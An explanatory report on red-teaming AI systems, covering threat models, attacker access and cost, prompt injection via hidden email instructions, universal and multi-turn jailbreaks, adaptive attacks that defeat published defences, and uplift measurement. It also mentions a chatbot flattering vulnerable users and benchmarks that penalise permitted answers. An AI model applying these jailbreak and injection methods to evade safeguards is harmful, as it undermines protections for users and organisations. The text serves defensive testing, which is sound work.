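It is worth testing a model by itself because many products can share it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could spread quietly to dozens of products and services built on the same technology. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that flaws often transfer between different AI systems too.

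Universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across a wide range of harmful requests, are a particular concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If companies using those models tested only their own finished products, many would waste effort finding the same flaw. In other companies' products, a filter might hide the flaw until somebody changed the filter.

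Testing the model alone covers most of what matters when there is little product around it. A customer who uses a model through an API may get something close to the model itself, and a person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's monitoring.

Separate tests also show what each safeguard contributes. Suppose the email assistant's model ignores the hidden instructions in 90 of 100 malicious emails. The company tests its outgoing mail filter with a model that always obeys those instructions, and the filter stops 90 of the 100 leaks. If the failures are unrelated, together the safeguards should let through about one leak. If both fail on the same ten emails, all ten will leak, because the filter catches none of the leaks the model allows.

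An end-to-end test would show the overall result but not the reason for it. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both independently and in realistic conditions, partly because a strong safeguard can mask a weak one. They also recommend that red teams test the monitoring by trying to complete a harmful task without setting off an alarm.

Testing the parts separately cannot replace testing the whole system. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can be vulnerable in combination, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Developers could reasonably test models and safeguards thoroughly, while the companies that deploy them test the complete product in the setting where it is used.

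### Should cybersecurity absorb AI red-teaming?

If so much depends on the software around the model, people who already test software seem well placed to test AI systems. Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialised part of cyber red-teaming. Cyber teams would add AI experts, or AI teams would add security experts, and both would consult people such as psychologists and chemists about harms outside their field. Sinha and colleagues argue that cybersecurity adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and can adapt again. The field also has some experience with flaws that nobody can fully fix, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry patches known Spectre attacks where possible and adds other defences to make new ones harder.

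Others think AI flaws differ in kind from conventional software flaws. CSET has described machine-learning vulnerabilities as often fundamentally different from cyber ones, and harder to identify precisely, because a model is shaped by data instead of by a programmer's logic. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that a conventional software vulnerability harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, whereas a biased model can do harm without affecting any of these. The paper adds that users expect a model to make some mistakes, so one junk email that gets past a spam filter is hardly worth reporting, unlike an easy method for getting any email past it.

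Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a separate process for reporting AI flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope. Developers would publish that purpose and scope in detail, and an independent panel would settle disputes about what counts as a flaw.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The case for a separate process is mostly about handling problems after they are found, and it gives a red team no reason to ignore the login page. Sinha and colleagues' main argument, that attackers take the easiest way in, is about finding problems and doesn't show that procedures for software bugs can deal with a biased model.

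FLARE-AI, a reporting system released in July 2026, combines both approaches. Zhu and colleagues built it to accept reports of any kind of AI flaw, including flaws unrelated to security, and to send one report to every affected organisation. Avijit Ghosh, who worked on it, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a separate process. But FLARE-AI connects to the existing process for software vulnerabilities at the CERT Coordination Center, part of the SEI, where Sinha works. The center's staff can give an AI flaw the same kind of public identifier as a software vulnerability. At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations, so it is too early to know how well the combination works.

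Companies' current rules would make a full merger difficult. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have and concentrate on traditional problems such as access to other people's accounts.

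Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They want an independent clearing house modelled on cybersecurity's. Either way, an AI red team that adopted the scope of a disclosure programme like Google's would have to leave out jailbreaks. Absorbing AI red-teaming into cybersecurity would require cybersecurity programmes to widen what they count as a reportable flaw.

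### People and institutions inside the boundary

Majumdar and colleagues would extend red-teaming beyond a product and its software. They propose "micro-level" red-teaming of the model and "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole life of an AI system, from inception, design, data and development to deployment, maintenance and retirement. They add a "meta" level for risks that arise when technology, organisations and their surroundings interact. Managers, lawyers and other non-technical staff would take part. Testers would use findings about the organisation to help decide what to test in the model, and would re-examine the organisation when they found flaws in the model.

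At inception, a red team would ask whether the email assistant needs to send email at all. If employees only want summaries, leaving out that ability would remove the outsider's most convenient way of receiving the list, before there was a model to attack. During maintenance, the team would check whether staff get so many false alarms that they have stopped reading them. At retirement, it would look for customer data in old backups. A company that only tested prompts on a finished assistant could miss all of this.

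A boundary this wide could make an exercise very hard to finish. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider long-term effects such as changes to the workforce, and it isn't obvious how a team would know it had done enough. A specific threat model would help by limiting what the team has to examine. For the customer list, the company needs to examine the people and procedures that could cause, prevent or detect the leak, but not the long-term effects on office work.

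Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but report no results from using it. They acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI systems, which behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. Van Tuyl's experience suggests that much of the practice does transfer, with some changes. Testers can still look for stolen tokens and excessive permissions in the usual way. But the same prompt injection may work once and fail the next time, so they have to repeat it and keep careful records.

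## What the attacker knows, can reach and can afford

The six flaws that could leak the customer list require different levels of access. Anyone can email the company, but only someone with an IT account can read the assistant's logs. To decide which flaws to test first, a red team has to describe the attacker in enough detail to tell which flaws that person could exploit and which would be worth the effort.

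Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether the attacker is the user or an outsider whose text the system reads, and what the attacker wants the model to do and why. They also suggest asking how many attackers there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are attacking, and whether they can keep querying it to look for weak spots. In the email example, the outsider wants to sell a customer list, works alone on an ordinary laptop, might guess the model from the vendor's publicity, and can't query the company's assistant.

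The usual labels, "white-box" and "black-box", don't establish what an attacker knows, can reach or can afford. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use them inconsistently. The white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another, and a third paper calls much the same attacker "gray-box". Some black-box attackers know nothing about the target, while others own models trained for the same task. Owning a similar model is a big advantage because the attacker can test attacks on it without using up queries to the target or alerting anybody.

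Knowing the defences also helps an attacker, though sometimes less than expected. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a prompt-injection defence that relies on a hidden check. Their automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

### What outsiders could reach in 2023

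Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked researchers' assumptions about attackers' access against real systems in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, send the model inputs, see its outputs or obtain the model itself, and compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require.

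| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must reach | Share of respondents whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model performs worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Corrupts training data so that a chosen trigger later produces a chosen output | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Inputs | 34.6%, or 4.1% if the attacker also needs the model itself |
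| Model stealing | Copies the model by sending it inputs and recording the answers | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out general facts about the training data | The model's weights | 4.8% |

Grosse and colleagues found that each of the six attacks was possible against at least one system, and concluded that all six apply in practice. But they also found research "too generous" to the attacker, particularly about how much data the attacker can alter and how many queries they can make.

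Of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 assumed an attacker who alters 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. They didn't ask survey respondents how much an attacker could alter, so they used the share of data that came from public sources as a stand-in. Few respondents took 10 to 30 per cent of their data from public sources. Many took none, and others took a great deal. The gap between the papers and practice is probably wider than these answers suggest, because a company that takes a fifth of its data from the web isn't letting one person rewrite that entire fifth.

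Access to queries was similarly all-or-nothing. Over a third of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about 16 per cent set no limit. Only 5 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight out of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed. But such an attack would also work where queries are unlimited, and about 29 per cent of respondents allowed at least 100. The typical paper can therefore fairly be called "too generous", but its attack is still relevant.

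These figures are from an earlier period. The survey left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, and the six attacks include neither jailbreaks nor indirect prompt injection, so the survey provides little evidence about the email assistant. Respondents reported on their own systems and could describe only the access routes they knew about. Grosse and colleagues warn that the true exposure may be higher, and that a security assessment shouldn't depend on settings that are easy to change, such as query limits.

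In a newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. The survey is small and asked more about concerns than about access, so it does not replace the one by Grosse and colleagues. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference, but a sample this small gives only a hint. Grosse and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found no link between respondents' knowledge of security and how much access their systems gave to outsiders. Worrying about attacks may not lead people to restrict access.

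### Attackers who guess

Many research attacks compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the model's answer, and use them to choose the most effective change. At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". After the discussions there, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote a 2023 paper for which they looked for evidence in the research literature, a company's records and a contest.

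A review of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, counting only expenses, and none counted human effort. Papers on attacks usually measured cost in queries, assuming that an attack needing fewer queries is cheaper.

A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples left the detector uncertain, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tricks that had been known for decades and that an attacker can devise without computing gradients. For instance, if a detector recognises a fake bank page by the bank's logo, a criminal can try leaving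 the logo out.

The contest, held in 2021, challenged teams to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more than the number of queries, and that an attack that uses fewer queries may take much longer. The order of submission is a rough measure of time, since a team may have started late or worked only at weekends. A real phisher would have no reason to limit queries unless they cost money or attracted attention.

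Real attackers may still compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues found no such case in a public database of AI incidents or among the phishing pages, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it never happens. They could also have missed such attacks because they looked at pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-made gradient attack would leave the detector confident that a page was safe, so no expert would have checked it.

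A gradient attack was also a good choice against at least one production system. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail scans attachments. Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware, then a model called Magika helps identify the file's type, and a scanner for that type examines the file more thoroughly. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so an outsider had white-box access to one part of a closed system. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers could fool Magika in 90 per cent of cases, so that the file went to the wrong scanner. They used this attack to send malware to themselves through Gmail.

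Making malware hard to recognise is normally laborious, so this route could save an attacker work. The researchers, who worked with Google, then helped build a stronger version, against which a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. They aimed to increase the effort an attack required until the model was no longer the weakest link, and don't claim to have removed the weakness. They acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't directly measure this effort, because a malicious file works just as well with 1,000 altered bytes as with ten.

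### Three routes to one customer list

Whether an attack is worth making depends on more than whether it works. For somebody who wants money, a simple estimate is:

*expected gain = chance of success × value of the goal − cost*

Suppose the outsider in the email example could sell the customer list for $10,000 and is considering three ways to get it. The first is a fake login page that steals an employee's password. The second is an email with a hidden instruction that the outsider writes by hand. The third is the same kind of email, but the outsider pays a specialist to tune the hidden instruction on a similar open-weight model. All the numbers here are invented.

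| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain | Cost with automation | Expected gain with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | 30% | $500 | $2,500 | $300 | $2,700 |
| Handwritten hidden instruction | 10% | $400 | $600 | $100 | $900 |
| Tuned hidden instruction | 40% | $6,000 | −$2,000 | $500 | $3,500 |

Without automation, the fake login page is the outsider's best choice. A red team that compared only success rates would rank the tuned instruction first, but the outsider would lose money on it. If an AI agent can do most of the specialist's work, the tuned instruction's cost falls to $500 and it becomes the most profitable route. Automation saves less on the login page because little of its cost was skilled labour. The tuned instruction becomes profitable when it costs less than $4,000, and more profitable than the automated login page when it costs less than $1,300.

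A different buyer can also change how the routes rank. If a competitor would pay $100,000 for the list, the tuned instruction has an expected gain of $34,000 even at the original costs, compared with $29,500 for the login page. Testers therefore can't tell which route to test first from a threat model that leaves out what the attacker wants.

An attack's chance of success often depends on several steps. The 30 per cent for the login page could come from a filter that misses half of such pages and employees who fall for 60 per cent of those they see. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that research on phishing detectors has neglected the second step, and ask whether pages altered to fool a detector also fool people. A page distorted enough to evade every detector may not convince an employee.

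This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest, and it works badly for attackers who don't mainly want money. It also needs numbers that a red team rarely has. But a rough guess can still be useful. If one route costs ten times as much as another, the team can ask what an attacker would gain by choosing it. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), which tests products that protect language models, bases its threat model on the cost-driven approach that Apruzzese and colleagues recommend.

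### When attacks become cheap

The example has only one victim, but many criminals attack thousands of people at once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by calculating an attack's value as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. An attacker can therefore gain by earning more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation.

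This helps explain why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each victim is worth $1, and that a usable flaw costs $1 million to find in the popular program and $20,000 in the obscure one. Attacking the popular program makes $9 million, while attacking the obscure one loses $10,000. If automation cuts the cost of finding the obscure program's flaw to $2,000, that attack makes $8,000. A small company that was safe because attacking it was unprofitable then becomes a worthwhile target.

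Cheap automation also lets attackers adapt to each victim. Until recently, they usually had to choose between studying one rich target closely and sending the same crude attack to millions of people. Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. An ordinary scanning tool found about 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 per cent correct. The ordinary tool cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Assuming an attacker could weed out false hits for free, the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

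Such prices soon become outdated. By the time of that study, a small model was more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of its price. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, cites work in which GPT-4 exploited publicly known software flaws for a few dollars each, less than a human attacker would cost. Carlini and colleagues expected financially motivated criminals to benefit most, because governments already had plenty of human experts, who in May 2025 were still better than models at finding flaws. Models have improved much since then, so that judgement needs revisiting. Unreliability is also less of a problem for an attacker than for most users of AI. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses roughly a tenth of the income.

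A red team's ranking of attack routes by cost can therefore go out of date even if the system under test hasn't changed. A team that ruled out the tuned instruction last year because it needed a $6,000 specialist should check what that route costs now.

### What a chatbot's attackers can do

Research assumptions about attacks on chatbots can be far from an attacker's real choices. An outsider attacking a hosted chatbot has black-box access, but Wang and colleagues say a realistic test should also limit the number of queries. An attacker who sends thousands of openly harmful requests will probably lose the account before finishing.

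A limit on queries often adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose a provider closes an account after ten suspicious requests and a new account costs an attacker $2. An attack that needs 500 such requests would use 50 accounts and cost $100, which many criminals could afford. GCG, the early suffix-search method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. An attack that needed that many suspicious requests would cost over $51,000 at the same hypothetical prices.

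Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute gradients on it, and Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can do this can generally also retrain the model a little, which is usually enough to break its safeguards. A prompt that defeats an open-weight model's refusals therefore adds little to the threat, because retraining is an easier way to get the same result. Wang and colleagues make an exception for developers who use full access to test and strengthen a model before offering it only through an API. These developers have better access than any customer will have, and find weaknesses that customers might discover more slowly.

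Many studies also look for a single message that produces forbidden output, whereas real users hold conversations. Wang and colleagues want testers to prioritise attacks that take many turns. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to longer conversations, and input and output filters handle single messages more easily. A patient user can begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the forbidden subject, and a chatbot with a memory may carry the effect into later sessions. The abstract of the talk *How (not) to hack AI?* also describes people who attack over several turns as very prevalent and mostly ignored by research. Neither source gives figures for how common these attackers are, but the method requires no expertise or equipment, so the argument that attackers take the easiest route also suggests that people would use it.

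Red teamers will differ from the attackers they imitate. Wang and colleagues ask red teams to assess this gap, because professional testers may have more skill than the attacker but less time or motivation. A team that fails to break a chatbot in a two-week exercise might still learn little about what a hostile user could do in a year.

### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Many security researchers would object to designing tests around cheap, simple attacks. Attackers do what is easiest now and switch to something else once a defence blocks it. Defenders have to commit to a design first, and attackers can study it before responding.

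Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks with little computing power. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, gave themselves ample resources, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. One defence marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. These two defences let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks, but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

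*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already circumvented seven of nine defences for image classifiers and similar models, all newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. It argued that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. It also reported that the success rate of prompt injection was falling but remained relatively high, based on developers' figures for major models released up to July 2025.

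Nasr, Carlini and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. The tuned instruction in the invented example supports their caution, since a defence that relied on the specialist's $6,000 fee would have failed as soon as the fee fell.

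However, an attacker who is strong in one respect may be weak in another. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a model that looks for intruders in network traffic. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, and called this "intentionally generous" because outsiders normally can't see or query such systems. They reason that a model which holds up under these conditions should do even better in realistic ones. That is true against weaker attackers who use the same methods. But their attacker makes only limited changes guided by gradients, while the phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied made other kinds of changes, such as removing a logo. A detector that resists every gradient-guided change could still fail against these.

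Worst-case testing can also lead people to undervalue defences that stop most attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, because such attackers are more common. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly acknowledge that filters their attacks defeated can still block unsophisticated or opportunistic ones. *How (not) to hack AI?* accepts that worst-case research has its place, but argues that it takes up too much of the literature and that researchers haven't carefully considered whether the jailbreaks it finds matter for real safety.

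Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini have used both approaches. They worked on the attack on the 12 defences, and also on the paper about the economics of exploits and the Gmail study, which aimed only to raise the attacker's costs. The right approach depends on the purpose of the test. Anyone who claims that a defence is robust should let the strongest available attackers try to break it. A company with three weeks to test its email assistant should begin with the routes that are cheap for likely attackers.

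Even then, the company's testers should adapt their attacks, because a realistic attacker with little money may still change the wording after a failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants, who had only limited information and feedback. Collectively, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the researchers' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a selected subset. The email assistant is unlikely to face 500 attackers at once, but the contest showed that attackers can adapt without white-box access or gradients. A fixed list of last year's attacks would therefore represent the outsider poorly, even if each attack was once realistic.

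### Harm without an attacker

Harm can occur without anyone wanting it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters vulnerable users and endorses their distorted or radicalised views. They add that a company may benefit from a fun and addictive product even if it is unhealthy for some users. The user here has no plan and needs no resources beyond those of ordinary use, so the calculation for the customer list doesn't apply.

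The number of people using the system matters much more here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the email assistant sends a file to the wrong person once in every 100,000 requests. An attacker who had to wait for that mistake would give up. But if 2,000 employees each make ten requests a day, that is 20,000 requests, and the company can expect a misdirected file about once every five working days. A red team looking for somebody with a motive would miss this, and a team that tried a few hundred prompts would probably never see it.

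The usual remedies also work differently on people who aren't attacking. Making attacks harder has no effect on them, and banning a distressed user may make matters worse. But ordinary users don't study a defence to get round it, so a fixed set of tests that resembles real use is more informative about accidents than about attacks, at least until the product or its users change.

A threat model for this kind of harm should still describe a person, but instead of motive and budget, it should cover who uses the system, what they use it for, how often, and what makes some of them more likely to come to harm. For a model deployed in a workplace, Wang and colleagues recommend that some testers behave like ordinary office workers while others play a malicious logged-in user. Testers acting as ordinary workers might ask the assistant to "send the list to Sam" in a company with three Sams, and check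 who receives it.

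## Measuring added harm instead of successful prompts

The red team also has to specify what harm would follow, whether the person in the threat model is a thief or an ordinary office worker. Microsoft's ontology puts this under "Impact". Most jailbreak tests only count successful prompts and don't specify the harm.

Suppose the outsider in the email example uses a jailbreak to get a chatbot to write a copy of the company's login page. A test would record this as a success. But the company loses its customer list only if the code works, the outsider knows how to put the page online, an email with the link gets past the company's filter, an employee types in a password, and the password is enough to log in. Even then, the chatbot has made little difference if the outsider could easily have bought a ready-made page from another criminal.

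The part of the risk that an AI system adds is called uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it for weapons of mass destruction as the increase in a non-expert's ability compared with public tools alone. The same idea works for other harms:

*uplift = chance of harm with the system − chance of harm with the best alternative*

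Both chances have to refer to the same attacker with the same goal. An answer that helps a novice a lot may not help an expert at all, so a team can't estimate uplift until it has decided who the attacker is and what else that person could use.

### A higher success rate with less added harm

Suppose the outsider now wants instructions for breaking into the company's mail server, and can use a web search, model A or model B. The numbers are invented. Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous column, so multiplying across a row gives the chance of harm.

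| Source | Gives an answer | Answer is correct and the outsider can follow it | Later steps succeed | Chance of harm | Uplift over web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% | – |
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% | None |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 50% | 12% | 7 percentage points |

Most of model A's answers are wrong, and the outsider would do slightly better with a search engine than with model A. Model B usually refuses, but its answers are good when it gives them. A red team that reported only attack success rates would still rank model A as far more dangerous, because attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time on model A and 30 per cent on model B.

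The outsider could also use a model and a web search together. If the model's errors were unrelated to the search's, adding model A to the search would raise the chance of harm from 5 to 8.6 per cent, and adding model B would raise it to 15.8 per cent. Much of a model's information comes from the web, so the errors probably are related and both figures are probably too high, but model B would still very likely add more than model A.

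The same subtraction works when the AI system is the target. In the earlier invented example, the fake login page worked 30 per cent of the time and the handwritten hidden instruction 10 per cent. An outsider who tried both would succeed 37 per cent of the time if the two chances were independent. If a stolen password would be just as useful without the assistant, the assistant's weakness raises the outsider's chance of success by seven percentage points, from 30 to 37 per cent. An attack success rate is more informative here than in a jailbreak test, because a successful attack means private data has left the company.

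### What a search engine already offers

Sinha and colleagues criticise jailbreak research for failing to consider other ways to produce or find the same content, such as a web search. They cite *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), itself a jailbreak benchmark with 510 harmful requests.

Mazeika and colleagues did consider web searches. One of them took 20 random requests from each of three sets and spent 10 minutes searching for answers on Google. The searches turned up answers to 55 per cent of the requests from the older MaliciousInstruct set and 50 per cent of those from AdvBench, but to none of the requests that HarmBench calls contextual. Wan and colleagues found that red-teaming papers reuse AdvBench more often than any other set. If anyone can quickly find answers to half of its requests, a high success rate on it is poor evidence of added harm. But the sample was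 small, so the true share for AdvBench could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and a determined attacker would search for longer than 10 minutes.

HarmBench's contextual requests come with specific background material. Published papers contain instructions for making an illegal drug, but comparing several of them by hand to find the method easiest to carry out unnoticed at home would take much longer than looking one up. A model that made this comparison would therefore add more harm than one that only repeated published instructions. Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher success rates on contextual requests than on other kinds, which is worrying because a search engine is least useful for these requests.

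HarmBench doesn't apply this standard throughout. Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of its 510 requests on older sets, reasoning that developers may want a model to refuse a request even if the answer is easy to find online. They also count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This rule is meant to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. HarmBench therefore supports the criticism of earlier work and partly addresses it, but its success rates still don't measure uplift.

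### Open-weight models as a substitute

Someone whom a chatbot has refused can download an open-weight model, and several companies' models may be available, so a search engine is no longer the obvious alternative. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that Scale AI ran on six models in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

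The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, with the two best under 1 per cent. Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing to tell a developer how a port scanner works protects nobody, because an attacker will use a more permissive model.

That seems right for a port scanner, which finds open ports on a network and is used by many defenders. But a closed model with few violations may still add harm. The judge decided whether an answer was specific, and a specific answer can be wrong, so a closed model that rarely complies could still be the better source, like model B. On the other hand, the 44 per cent may understate what the open-weight model offers, because users can retrain it to remove most of its refusals.

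Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells red-teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies. It benefits when readers conclude that models differ widely and that telling them apart takes careful work, though this is no reason to dismiss the numbers.

For its client work, Scale uses a more detailed scoring system than a count of violations. Graders score the user's request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score what they call capability uplift, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation has to write the code as well. Together the two scores determine how serious a finding is. A working scanner is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical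 one if the user named a target.

This is clearly better than counting successful prompts, because it covers how usable an answer is and how much work remains. But it doesn't subtract what the user could have got elsewhere, so a working tool would get the same score whether it was unique to that model or available from a dozen others.

Subtracting the alternative creates its own problem, because the alternative keeps changing. If someone released an open-weight model that gave the outsider a 12 per cent chance of success, model B's uplift would fall from seven percentage points to zero, even though model B would be as helpful to the outsider as before. Every company could then argue that its model adds nothing beyond what its competitors' models provide, while the help available to attackers kept growing.

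The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why the choice of comparison matters. Reflection gave ten novices its new model, Beam, and ten others a different company's model, Kimi K3, then compared their written plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work. Even a much larger trial of this design could only show whether Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does, and both might help a great deal. A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to ask this narrower question, but a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI models have become needs a comparison with novices who have no AI.

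### When two success rates can be compared

A red team may still want to use success rates to compare two models or two attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, argues that many published comparisons don't support their conclusions.

The paper treats a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. What it estimates is the chance of success under a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

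- a criterion for what counts as success
- a distribution of goals, which describes the harmful things attackers ask for and how often they ask for each
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints

Two rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. A doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients took part.

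The paper finds a similar mismatch in a well-known comparison of jailbreaks. One method, which changes the settings a model uses to choose its words, had a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for GCG, the suffix-search method. But the researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and picked the most harmful one, while GCG got a single answer. If one attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

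*1 − (1 − p)^k*

With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone with a downloaded model can try 392 times and keep the best result, while an outsider who sends one email to the company's assistant gets a single attempt, with a chance of success nearer 1 per cent.

The Microsoft researchers then repeated part of the experiment. On a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, the chance that a single answer would succeed stayed at about 20 per cent under almost every setting. More random settings mainly raised the chance that at least one of many answers would succeed. In another experiment, they sent a Llama 2 model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, without a jailbreak. At least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak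 methods had scored 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts may account for much of the success credited to jailbreak methods.

Some test requests aren't harmful. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't forbid on any ordinary reading. The researchers judged that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such questions gets a worse safety score for behaving as its developer intended. *How (not) to hack AI?* similarly argues that success rates often reflect a trend away from judgemental refusals, and that many benchmarks don't match current safety policies.

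Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is:

*(share of real successes that the judge catches × α) + (share of failures that it wrongly counts × (1 − α))*

If half of all attacks succeed on each of two models, the judge's errors can still make their measured success rates differ. Suppose that on the first model, the judge catches 90 per cent of the successes but counts 30 per cent of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of the successes and counts 16 per cent of the failures as successes, which gives 46 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors caused the difference.

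Real judges differ by more than this. In one study the paper discusses, a simple rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the order of the two models.

A team could meet both of the paper's requirements and still count answers that harm nobody. But the framework lets teams choose the criterion for success, so a team could count only correct answers that aren't available elsewhere. The success rate would then be much closer to a measure of uplift, though each answer would take far longer to judge.

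### What happens when people use the answers

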